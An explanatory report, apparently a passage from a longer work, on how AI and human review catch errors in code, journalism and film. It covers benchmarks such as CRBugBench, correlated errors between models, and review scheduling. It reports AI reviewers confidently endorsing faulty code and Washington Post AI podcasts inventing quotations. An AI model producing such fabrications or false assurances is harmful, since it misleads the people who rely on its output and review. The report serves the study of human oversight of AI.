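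A test can also pass because it never ran. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined a set of programming problems that researchers use to evaluate AI reviewers. The published code defined the tests for each problem but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. When Farrag ran the tests properly, none of those 252 passed. Before relying on a new automated gate, a team should try it on work the team knows is bad.

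### Checking against a written requirement

Farrag also had six recent AI models judge short programs against a written statement of what each program should do. The models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and wrongly rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. When Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, they rejected 5.9% of the correct programs.

Suppose a team reviews 100 programs, 10 of them faulty. At these rates the AI would flag nearly all of the faulty programs, along with about three of the 90 correct ones, or five if it also had to explain and fix. The explanations may be worth the extra false alarms, since 93% of the fixes for faulty programs passed the tests. But when a model wrongly rejected a correct program, 29% of its fixes failed the tests or didn't run. A team should therefore rerun its tests after every fix, including a reviewer's.

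The AI reviewers were sometimes right when the benchmark was wrong. Farrag checked the programs against stronger tests and removed those with doubtful labels, and the AI reviewers still seemed to reject 10.6% of the correct programs. A closer look at the disputed cases showed that dozens of these programs were faulty. One systematic check found 39 of them, and in 29 cases an AI reviewer had already identified the defect.

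These were short programs with clear requirements, and the models may have seen some of the public problems in training. Requirements for real projects are often longer and less complete.

### Correlated errors between AI models

Many teams have a second AI model review the work of the first. This helps little if both models make the same mistakes, as is true of two human reviewers.

Zietsman (2026) tested this by planting one bug in each of five small functions and having Claude review each function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook errors, such as a mishandled leap year, and Claude caught them every time.

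In the second experiment, the code broke industry conventions. One function, for example, used a straight line to estimate interest rates between two known points, although bond markets use a logarithmic method. At first the description above each function stated the convention, so Zietsman had unintentionally given Claude a specification. After Zietsman made the descriptions neutral, Claude caught three bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of them. It missed the interest-rate bug every time, raising a different concern and declaring the function correct.

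The third experiment used new bugs and four AI reviewers, two of which, Claude and Amazon Q, were based on Anthropic models. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer caught the bug.

| Function with the planted bug | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for an aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
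| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of electricity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aircraft function swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude presented the swapped times as the official rule, so its review would have made a reader more confident in the faulty code. All four reviewers missed the medical error, which broke a rule about what codes can be the main diagnosis. Pooling the four reviewers' findings would have caught four of the five bugs, the same as using Gemini alone.

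Tests caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, so the result shows only that a test works when someone has thought to write it. The experiments are also too small to give general catch rates, and tiny clues affected the results. Amazon Q caught the gas bug every time until Zietsman deleted an unused line that hinted at the answer.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used a larger set of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, all written by Claude, with five planted errors in each. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer. The gain was also smaller with some other pairs of reviews.

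In the main comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35 of the same ones. Two independent reviewers with those totals would have had about 24 in common (56 × 64 / 150). The models therefore tended to find the same errors, though each also found many that the other missed. The counts are approximate because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand.

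The second model seemed to help most with prose. On the tutorials, every arrangement that included another company's model scored higher than every Claude-only arrangement, but Claude did best on its own code. Song also ran a small fact-checking test with 12 news articles. Over three reviews each, Claude found 55.8% of the errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7%, and the two together found 86.0%. Some false alarms in the main experiment came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. For example, it reported that a real software tool did not exist. A newsroom could expect similar false alarms about events after the model's training.

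### CRBugBench

Developers rarely have a complete specification for a real code change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents review such changes. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, searched the histories of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had pointed out half of these bugs before the change was merged. The other half were found after merging, and the researchers traced each one to the pull request that had introduced it. This produced 1,000 review tasks, and two private code collections at one large company supplied another 800.

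In each task, the agent receives the pull request and a copy of the project as it stood at the time, but isn't told that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings in order of severity, and three AI models vote on whether any of the first five describes the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, the votes agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' judgement.

| Model reviewing open-source code | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found only after merging | Average cost per review |
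|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.20 |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of all the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Anthropic has since released newer models, so today's best agents may do better. Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that people found only after merging. This is the better guide to what an agent adds to a team that already reviews its code, because those bugs had already got past any human review.

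Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on open-source code. A reviewer could find about 46% of the open-source bugs by reading only the changed lines, but only 23% of the private ones. Finding the others required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. The difference in how many bugs could be found from the changed lines explained only a fifth of the gap in the agents' performance.

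In the open-source projects, agents missed more bugs when a change was large or mixed several kinds of file, such as source code, tests and configuration. They also did worse on pull requests meant to fix an earlier bug, perhaps because they focused on whether the fix worked and overlooked new problems. They had more trouble catching usability faults and less severe bugs.

Agents usually opened the right file but often missed the bug. Across six leading models, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of the reviews, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. They spent about three-quarters of their steps reading and searching the code, and only 8% running it.

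An agent can also repeat an error in the author's description. In one task, a code comment and the pull request text both said what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. Every model approved it. Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't help if both models rely on the same wrong description.

Mixing models brought little benefit on CRBugBench either. When three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each change and another agent combined their findings, the catch rate rose from 65.6% to 68.0% for bugs found before merging and from 49.0% to 53.6% for the others. Three different models caught 66.8% and 52.8%. Asking a single GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list was cheaper and slightly better, catching 71.3% and 54.0%.

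Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Claude Opus 5 could together catch 82.1% of the bugs. They count every bug found before merging as a human success and add the agent's share of the rest (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.642 = 0.821). The estimate assumes that people would still find all the same bugs when they can see an agent's comments. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the known bug accounts for only one of them. The others may be real problems or false alarms, and someone has to check them.

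The researchers would allow AI review without human supervision only for small, narrowly defined changes with minor consequences. Their caution is justified. If AI writes sound code 90% of the time and the only reviewer is Claude Opus 5, which catches 71.9% of the faulty changes, about 30 in every 1,000 released changes would be faulty.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. In two of the three groups of projects, reviews started by AI agents or involving several agents led to faster decisions. Review quality did not improve, and most combinations of people and AI had more warning signs than human review alone.

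The warning signs included changes of more than 500 lines and authors who relied on one reviewer for at least half their pull requests. A project where the same agent reviews every change always shows the second sign, even if people also review them. Zhong and colleagues did not count bugs, so their results are better evidence about speed than about quality.

### AI comments as an aid to human reviewers

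Even if AI can't replace the human reviewer, it might still help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 experienced developers, who reviewed small programs with planted faults. They reviewed some programs without AI help and others starting from a review by GPT-4.

Developers who reviewed code with AI comments reported more problems, but the additional ones were mostly minor. They found no more of the serious ones, because they tended to concentrate on the lines the AI had commented on. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers typically found 50% with or without AI help. If those with help had found everything GPT-4 caught and half of what it missed, they would have reached about 71%.

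The researchers also wrote reviews that listed every planted fault and told developers that an AI had written the reviews. Developers with these reviews typically reported all the faults but saved no time, since they still had to understand and check each comment. They took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 minutes without help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AI comments have improved since GPT-4, but better comments may make reviewers rely on them more. The estimate of 82.1% for people and Claude Opus 5 therefore looks optimistic, unless the people do their own review before they see the agent's. Tufano and colleagues recommend that order. It won't save the reviewer time, but it should keep the two sets of findings more independent.

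People and AI tend to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT's comments on 179 pull requests with those of the original reviewers. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the issues that people had raised, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. On CRBugBench, people were better at noticing code that is hard to maintain, and agents were better at finding severe bugs.

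AI comments can also slow a team down. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a GPT-4 review tool at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend varied between projects.

Developers may like AI review tools anyway. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tried two designs with ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Most preferred to start from an AI review, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But reviewers are least able to tell what the AI has missed when they don't know the code.

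### Matching quotations to recordings

In a newsroom, a fixed test can check a quotation from a document by searching the document for the exact words. Checking a quotation from a recording is harder, because software must first turn the sound into text, and the transcript used to write the draft may contain the same errors. Transcribing the recording with a second speech program would be a more independent check, but both programs might get the same mumbled word wrong.

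A newsroom could instead use software to find each quotation or figure in the interview recording and have a person listen to those clips. If a draft had six quotations or figures and each clip lasted 20 seconds, the reporter could check them all in about two minutes, compared with 25 minutes for the whole transcript in the earlier example. Saving that much time would remove most of the reason for leaving transcription unchecked.

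Checking paraphrases takes more judgement. An AI model could compare a paraphrase with its source passage, which should help catch errors like the false summary of Pierre Poilievre's views. But editors can disagree about whether a paraphrase is fair, so the model would be most useful for flagging the ones an editor should check.

Song's 12 articles are the only news stories in these experiments, and none involved audio. A newsroom could test a tool itself by altering some quotations in old stories whose recordings it has kept, then measuring what share of the changes the tool catches.

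### Quality control in film delivery

Film distributors have long combined fixed tests with human inspection. Govind and Balachandran (2015) described Netflix's quality control as a mix of automated and manual checks. According to Netflix's *What is QC?*, outside specialists examine all content for technical faults before release and check it against Netflix's delivery specifications. For some titles, they watch the whole programme, frame by frame if necessary.

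The error codes Netflix gives these specialists range from faults a program can measure, such as sound that is too loud or bright areas that have lost their detail, to faults that take judgement to spot. A crew member accidentally caught in the shot is harder for a program to find, because it has to recognise that the person doesn't belong there. Two codes apply to animation. One is for incomplete outlines and the other is for "intersection errors", which presumably means objects that pass through each other.

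Software's main advantage is coverage. The Broadcast Bridge's *Understanding Quality Control for File-Based Video Workflows* notes that operators often have time to watch only a few minutes at the start, middle and end of a programme, while software can check every frame faster than normal playback. An operator who watches 9 minutes of a 90-minute film has a 10% chance of seeing a fault that appears once at a random moment.

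Some fixed tests work as review gates. Venera's *Delivering to NETFLIX?* explains that a delivery that fails the test program Photon does not go to Netflix. Another test looks for flashing images that could trigger epileptic seizures. Venera sells quality-control software, so it has an interest in recommending automation, but both tests suit machines well because their rules are explicit.

Netflix has also automated an earlier check. TVBEurope's *How Netflix automates pixel error detection to enhance QC process* describes software that looks for bright spots in the footage early in production, before they become expensive to correct.

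These technical checks are poorly suited to catching the errors that generative AI makes. A film can have the right loudness and no faulty pixels while an actor's face warps in the background. To catch that, someone has to watch the shot, or an AI model has to compare the face with other footage of the actor. Yang, Farrag, Song and Zietsman measured catch rates for code and text, so a studio can't use their results to predict how well such a model would work.

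### Continuity checks in animation

An animation studio could turn some continuity rules into fixed tests because it already has the right answers in digital form. For example, a program could compare the colour of a character's coat in every drawing with the colour model. The studio would have to run this test before compositing, because compositors deliberately change colours to match a scene's lighting. In 3D animation, the scene file records the position of every object, so a program could list the frames in which a hand passes through a cup.

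Other rules require comparing the image with the design drawings. To check that a scar is on the correct cheek, a program must first work out which way the character is facing. A model might manage this in a close-up but fail when the character is small or half hidden. Timing is even harder to check, because the right moment for Pocoyo to snap into a pose depends on the joke.

A studio could measure all of these checks the way Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench. When a director sends back a shot, the studio would keep the rejected version and the director's note. It could then show an AI reviewer the rejected version without the note and count how often the reviewer finds the same fault.

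## Where should reviews sit?

Tests and AI reviewers can do some of the checking, but people still have to do the rest, and they rarely have time to look at every step. Suppose a newsroom makes a long feature in ten AI steps and its editor has time for three reviews. The editor could review each of the first three steps, spread the reviews out, or keep them all for the end. Waiting lets the editor see more of the work at once, but by then a mistake at step 2 may have affected eight later steps, and the mistakes that ruin long runs by AI agents usually happen early.

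Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat the placement of reviews as a scheduling problem. They recommend starting reviews early and keeping the gaps between them constant or lengthening them.

### A model of review timing

In the model, the reviewer knows what the finished work should be like, while the AI has only a short brief. Just after a review, the AI has a fairly good idea of what the reviewer wants. As it works alone, the difference between its output and the reviewer's wishes, called *misalignment*, grows with every step. In the simplest version, it grows by the same amount each time, so the expected misalignment at the third step after a review is three times that at the first.

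A review removes part of the error in the steps since the previous review. The *revision factor*, κ, is the share that remains, so κ = 0.5 means that a review halves the error. Reviews also cost more as the work gets longer, because there is more to read. A review after step 8 costs four times as much as one after step 2. The *cost ratio*, η, compares the cost of reading one step's output with the error that builds up in one step. The best schedule has the lowest value of

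total = error left in the finished work + η × (sum of the step numbers where reviews take place)

Suppose there are ten steps and three reviews, with κ = 0.5 and η = 0.2, and the error of the first step after a review counts as 1. If the reviews come after steps 2, 5 and 8, the first two steps have errors of 1 and 2, and the review cuts their total from 3 to 1.5. Each of the next two groups has errors of 1, 2 and 3, and a review cuts their total from 6 to 3. No review follows steps 9 and 10, so their errors of 1 and 2 remain. The error left is 1.5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10.5, and reading adds 0.2 × (2 + 5 + 8) = 3, for a total of 13.5.

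No other schedule with three reviews does better. Luo and Ding's algorithm finds it by starting with reviews after steps 1, 2 and 3, then placing the other seven steps one at a time where each adds least to the total. A step added before the first review delays all three reviews, so it adds 3 × 0.2 in reading. A step added between the first and second reviews delays two, and one added between the second and third delays only the last. A step added after the last review adds no reading, but no review reduces its error.

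| Step to place | Added cost before the first review | Before the second | Before the third | After the third | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | After the third |
| 2nd | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | Before the third |
| 3rd | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Before the second |
| 4th | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Before the first |
| 5th | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | Before the third |
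| 6th | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Before the second |
| 7th | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | After the third |

The result is two steps before the first review, three before the second, three before the third and two at the end.

With η = 0.6, reading is more of a burden, and the same procedure puts the reviews after steps 1, 4 and 8. If reading is almost no burden, they are evenly spaced, after steps 3, 6 and 9. Above η = 6, the three reviews come after the first three steps, and the AI does the remaining seven without review.

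Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between reviews should grow whenever error increases with the number of steps since the last review and later reviews cost more. This is because putting off an early review also puts off every review after it. Their proof covers only the gaps that end in a review, so it doesn't limit how much work can follow the last review.

Nobody has measured κ or η for a newsroom or a studio. Luo and Ding suggest that people choose κ according to how effective they feel their reviews are. That is a poor guide, since the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment were usually confident about the defects they had missed. But the schedule isn't very sensitive to this mistake. If a reviewer assumes that each review leaves 50% of the error when it really leaves 80%, the best places to review with η = 0.2 are still after steps 2, 5 and 8, though the final error is 15 units instead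 of the expected 10.5.

The user also has to choose the number of reviews. With η = 0.2, adding a fourth review and placing the four after steps 2, 4, 6 and 9 would lower the total from 13.5 to 12.7. But the algorithm counts only the reviewer's reading, not the interruption, so it underestimates the burden of extra reviews.

### Two experiments with AI reviewers

Luo and Ding tested six review schedules on two kinds of work, each done in ten steps. In one, an AI agent built ten web pages section by section. A reviewer compared screenshots with a design document that the agent never saw, and sent back corrections. In the other, an agent wrote the survey of earlier research for each of 40 papers accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, given only the paper's title and abstract. The reviewer had the authors' own survey. Quality is scored from 1 to 10.

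| Reviews after steps | Web pages: quality | Web pages: cost | Literature reviews: quality | Literature reviews: tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.36 | 0 | 3.93 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6.21 | 6 | 4.86 | 511 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 7.74 | 10 | 4.94 | 819 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 7.04 | 14 | 5.06 | 1,122 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 7.56 | 15 | 5.01 | 1,180 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 6.58 | 24 | 5.05 | 1,797 |

Web pages reviewed after steps 1, 3 and 6 scored 7.74 with a review effort of 10, while pages with three late reviews scored 6.58 with an effort of 24. Pages without any review scored 4.36. Pages reviewed after steps 2, 5 and 8 scored 7.56, which is too close to 7.74 to separate given standard errors of about 0.2, so the schedule matters less than the first comparison suggests. Bunching the reviews at the start or end of the work gave lower scores. The effort figures, listed in the cost column, are the sums of the step numbers,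 so they restate the assumption that late reviews take more effort.

The literature reviews improved by about one point with any kind of review. Scores hardly differed across the five review schedules, ranging from 4.86 to 5.06 with standard errors between 0.12 and 0.18, but the late schedule required 3.5 times as much reading as the earliest one.

AI models played the human reviewer in both experiments. The model that gave the feedback also scored the finished work, so it may have given higher scores to work that followed its advice. A model doesn't tire or skim, so the experiments can't show whether a person would read a long draft as carefully as a short one. The AI reviewer also had a finished answer to compare the work with, unlike an editor commissioning a story. Luo and Ding say the results on literature reviews inspired their principle, so those results aren't an independent test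 of it.

### What the model leaves out

Neither worked schedule includes a review of steps 9 or 10. Luo and Ding call a review at the very end "appealing" in practice, but their formula doesn't require one. If the third review has to come after step 10, the best schedule for η = 0.2 puts reviews after steps 3, 6 and 10, and the total rises from 13.5 to 14.8.

The formula does not include what an error costs after release. Raising the cost of every error would not fix this, because doubling it has the same effect on the schedule as halving the cost of reading. Even if reading is free, the best places for reviews are after steps 3, 6 and 9, which leaves step 10 unread. The best schedule includes a final review only if reviews are very effective and reading costs little. With κ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, for example, the reviews fall after steps 3, 6 and 10.

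The model leads to this answer because it uses average error, and a step soon after a review is, on average, close to what the reviewer wants. A single bad sentence can do more damage than you would expect from that average. If the chatbot's comment in Marie Claire Australia arrived with the last paste, no earlier review could have caught it.

The model makes two other simplifications that matter for creative work. Its third review covers all eight steps but improves only the three since the previous review, whereas an editor who rereads a whole draft may notice an error they missed the first time. The model also gives every step the same weight, although a wrong storyboard panel can waste weeks of drawing and a slightly wrong colour can take a morning to fix.

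Reviewers could use a rough estimate of the missing cost:

harm from an escaped error = people reached before the fix × harm to each person that the fix does not undo

Suppose 200 people a minute read the bridge story online, and someone notices "fifty weeks" after half an hour. By then, 6,000 readers have seen the error. If the paper prints 50,000 copies, the error reaches everyone who buys one. If the developer first shows the detour map to 5% of the same online visitors, a faulty route reaches about 300 people in half an hour. These figures are invented. The story therefore needs a more careful last check before it is printed than before it goes online.

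### Effects reviews while shots are still rough

Film crews already schedule many reviews according to how expensive a later change would be. In a shot with a computer-generated creature, artists first reproduce the real camera's movement, then block out the action with a plain grey model. They refine the animation before adding fur, lighting and shadows and combining the result with the filmed footage.

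The effects supervisor reviews work in progress in regular sessions called *dailies*. While the creature is still grey, the supervisor can judge whether it is the right size, stands in the right place and seems to have weight. If the director wants it to come in from the left at this stage, one animator may lose a day. Once the shot is lit, the same request can send it back through several departments and hours of rendering. The supervisor therefore tries to settle the movement before anyone starts on the fur, and the director sees selected versions before accepting the finished shot.

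Each of these reviews focuses on one new layer, so a late session need not take much longer than an early one. By Luo and Ding's reasoning, the reviews should therefore be spaced fairly evenly rather than clustered near the start. Their formula better fits an editor who rereads a growing text.

Generated video skips the grey stage, when reviewers can judge movement on its own. A model returns fur, light and movement together, and the polish can distract a reviewer from bad movement. A studio can restore the stage by animating a rough version first, as the makers of *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* did, and having the director approve the movement before a model generates the finished video. For some AI uses, Netflix's written approval comes even earlier.

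### What the maker can undo after release

| Release | What the maker can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web software | Restore the previous version, often within minutes | Deleted or leaked data, failed purchases |
| Streamed film or series | Replace the file | What early viewers saw and copied |
| Cinema film | Replace the digital file in rare cases | The audiences who have already paid and watched |
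| Online story | Correct it, add a note or remove it | Readers who never come back, and copies elsewhere |
| Printed page | Print a correction in a later issue | Every copy already sold |

Software teams can use the release itself as a kind of review. They give a new version to a small share of users, watch for failures, and widen the release only if nothing goes wrong. The early users find some of the faults that tests and reviewers missed. This works well for a fault like a broken button, but badly for a change that deletes customer records, because restoring the old code doesn't restore the records. A careful team therefore has a person review that step before it runs.

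A streaming service can quietly correct a film or series by replacing the file. In May 2019, HBO digitally removed a stray coffee cup from an episode of *Game of Thrones* within days of its first broadcast. Correcting a film in cinemas is harder and studios seldom do it, although Universal sent cinemas a version of *Cats* with improved effects just after it opened in December 2019. Studios can't change discs they have already sold. Replacing a file also does little if a series used a performer's likeness without permission, because people have already seen the performance.

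A printed page can't be changed. When the Chicago Sun-Times learned that its summer reading list contained invented books, it removed the section from its electronic edition, but readers already had the printed copies, as Tobitt recounts. The Grind, a print magazine in Toronto, found its problem before printing. In June 2025 its editors discovered that the writer of an article about two local restaurants was based outside Canada, and the writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors checked the other articles they had commissioned, strongly suspected that AI had written seven of them, and delayed the issue. This late review kept the articles out of print, and the editors have since begun to fact-check drafts early in the process, as Luo and Ding's model recommends.

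Online corrections often come late, even though they look easier to make. In March 2026, the New York Times acted on the book review that contained material from the Guardian, two months after publishing it. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland published an article with disputed quotations in September 2025 and removed it on 31 October. Business Insider took down 38 essays in September 2025 after finding that one contributor had misrepresented their identity in two of them.

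A note at the top of a page helps people who open the page later, but it can't reach those who read the story on its first day or saw only a screenshot. An editor knows who was misquoted, though, and can contact them directly. The editor of the Scottish journal did this, apologising to the people quoted in the article.

### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025 the Washington Post added AI-generated podcasts to its mobile app. Listeners choose the topics, length and AI hosts, and the software turns the paper's reporting into a spoken programme. Tani (2025) reports in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* that within two days, four people at the paper had described mistakes ranging from mispronounced words to invented or misattributed quotations. The software had also presented a source's opinion as the paper's own position.

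The Post had reviewed the product before release. *Iterate through* (Tani, 2025) reports internal test results shared with the news site Semafor. In three rounds, testers judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable. The review concluded that "further small prompt changes" were unlikely to improve the results much without adding risk. The product team still recommended going ahead, with a label and a promise to keep working with the newsroom on the problems.

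The failure rate probably overstates how many scripts contained a serious error, since testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt. The Post did not publish the figures itself, but it has confirmed that the product was an unfinished "Beta" version and was labelled as one. TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports that the paper intended to continue.

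If the leaked results are accurate, the tests came at a sensible point, after the AI's last step and before any listener heard the output. But they did not work as a review gate, because a failed check still led to a recommendation to release.

The paper's spokesperson defended the launch as the normal way to build digital products, and software companies do test new features on real users. But a software company can fix a broken feature in the next version, while a listener who has heard a made-up quote from a senator may not hear the next version. OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reports that a note in the app also told listeners to "verify information" against the source articles. This leaves the last review to people who chose audio so that they wouldn't have to read. The newsroom's union contrasted this approach with the paper's practice of issuing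 a correction whenever a story contains an error.

Ordinary editing is impractical for personalised programmes because different listeners get different scripts. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, recommends that people who delegate routine work review at least a sample of it, since they otherwise lose sight of how the AI produces its output. A sample would have been enough to judge this tool. If 68% of scripts are unpublishable, an editor who reads three has a 97% chance of finding at least one bad script. At a failure rate of 5%, the editor would have to read about 60 for a similar chance. But sampling only helps the paper decide whether to keep the tool running, and listeners can still get bad scripts that nobody sampled. The paper could check the quotations in every script with an exact-word search of the source article.

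### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site broke down several times in a week. During one six-hour outage, customers could not check out or see prices. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times then reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The report quickly became an example of a company putting people back in charge of AI.

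Amazon denies a newspaper report that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, though it has confirmed that it updated its internal guidance. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that its cloud division was not affected. By its account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems then let the mistake spread more widely than they should have.

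Other reports describe a different kind of rule, based on how critical the system is. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. She also relays the Financial Times's finding that an early version of a meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days, engineers working on about 335 important systems would need to have two people review each change and to document it in an approval tool.

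Amazon's denial and this second set of reports can both be true. The denial is about approval for engineers who use AI, while the reported 90-day rule covers changes to particular systems, whether a person or AI wrote them. But the reports of that rule are based on internal documents, and Amazon's statement doesn't confirm it.

A rule based on the system being changed would also have suited the incident better. If Amazon's account is right, a person wrote the change after reading bad advice, so a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have applied. A rule for all AI-assisted work might have applied, but only if the engineer mentioned asking the tool. If every change to a critical system needed a second reviewer, someone would have reviewed this one, but they would still have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error.

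*AI Usage Principles* (2026), from the software company GitLab, tells staff to match their scrutiny to the "blast radius", meaning how much damage a failure could do. Infrastructure settings and services with promised levels of availability get the same rigorous review however they were produced. An internal tool can get less review if its failure would be a small inconvenience.

The figures NDTV relays show that a quick repair may recover little. Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. The documents attribute the larger loss to a change that someone deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, Amazon already had a review at the correct point, but an engineer could still release the change without it.
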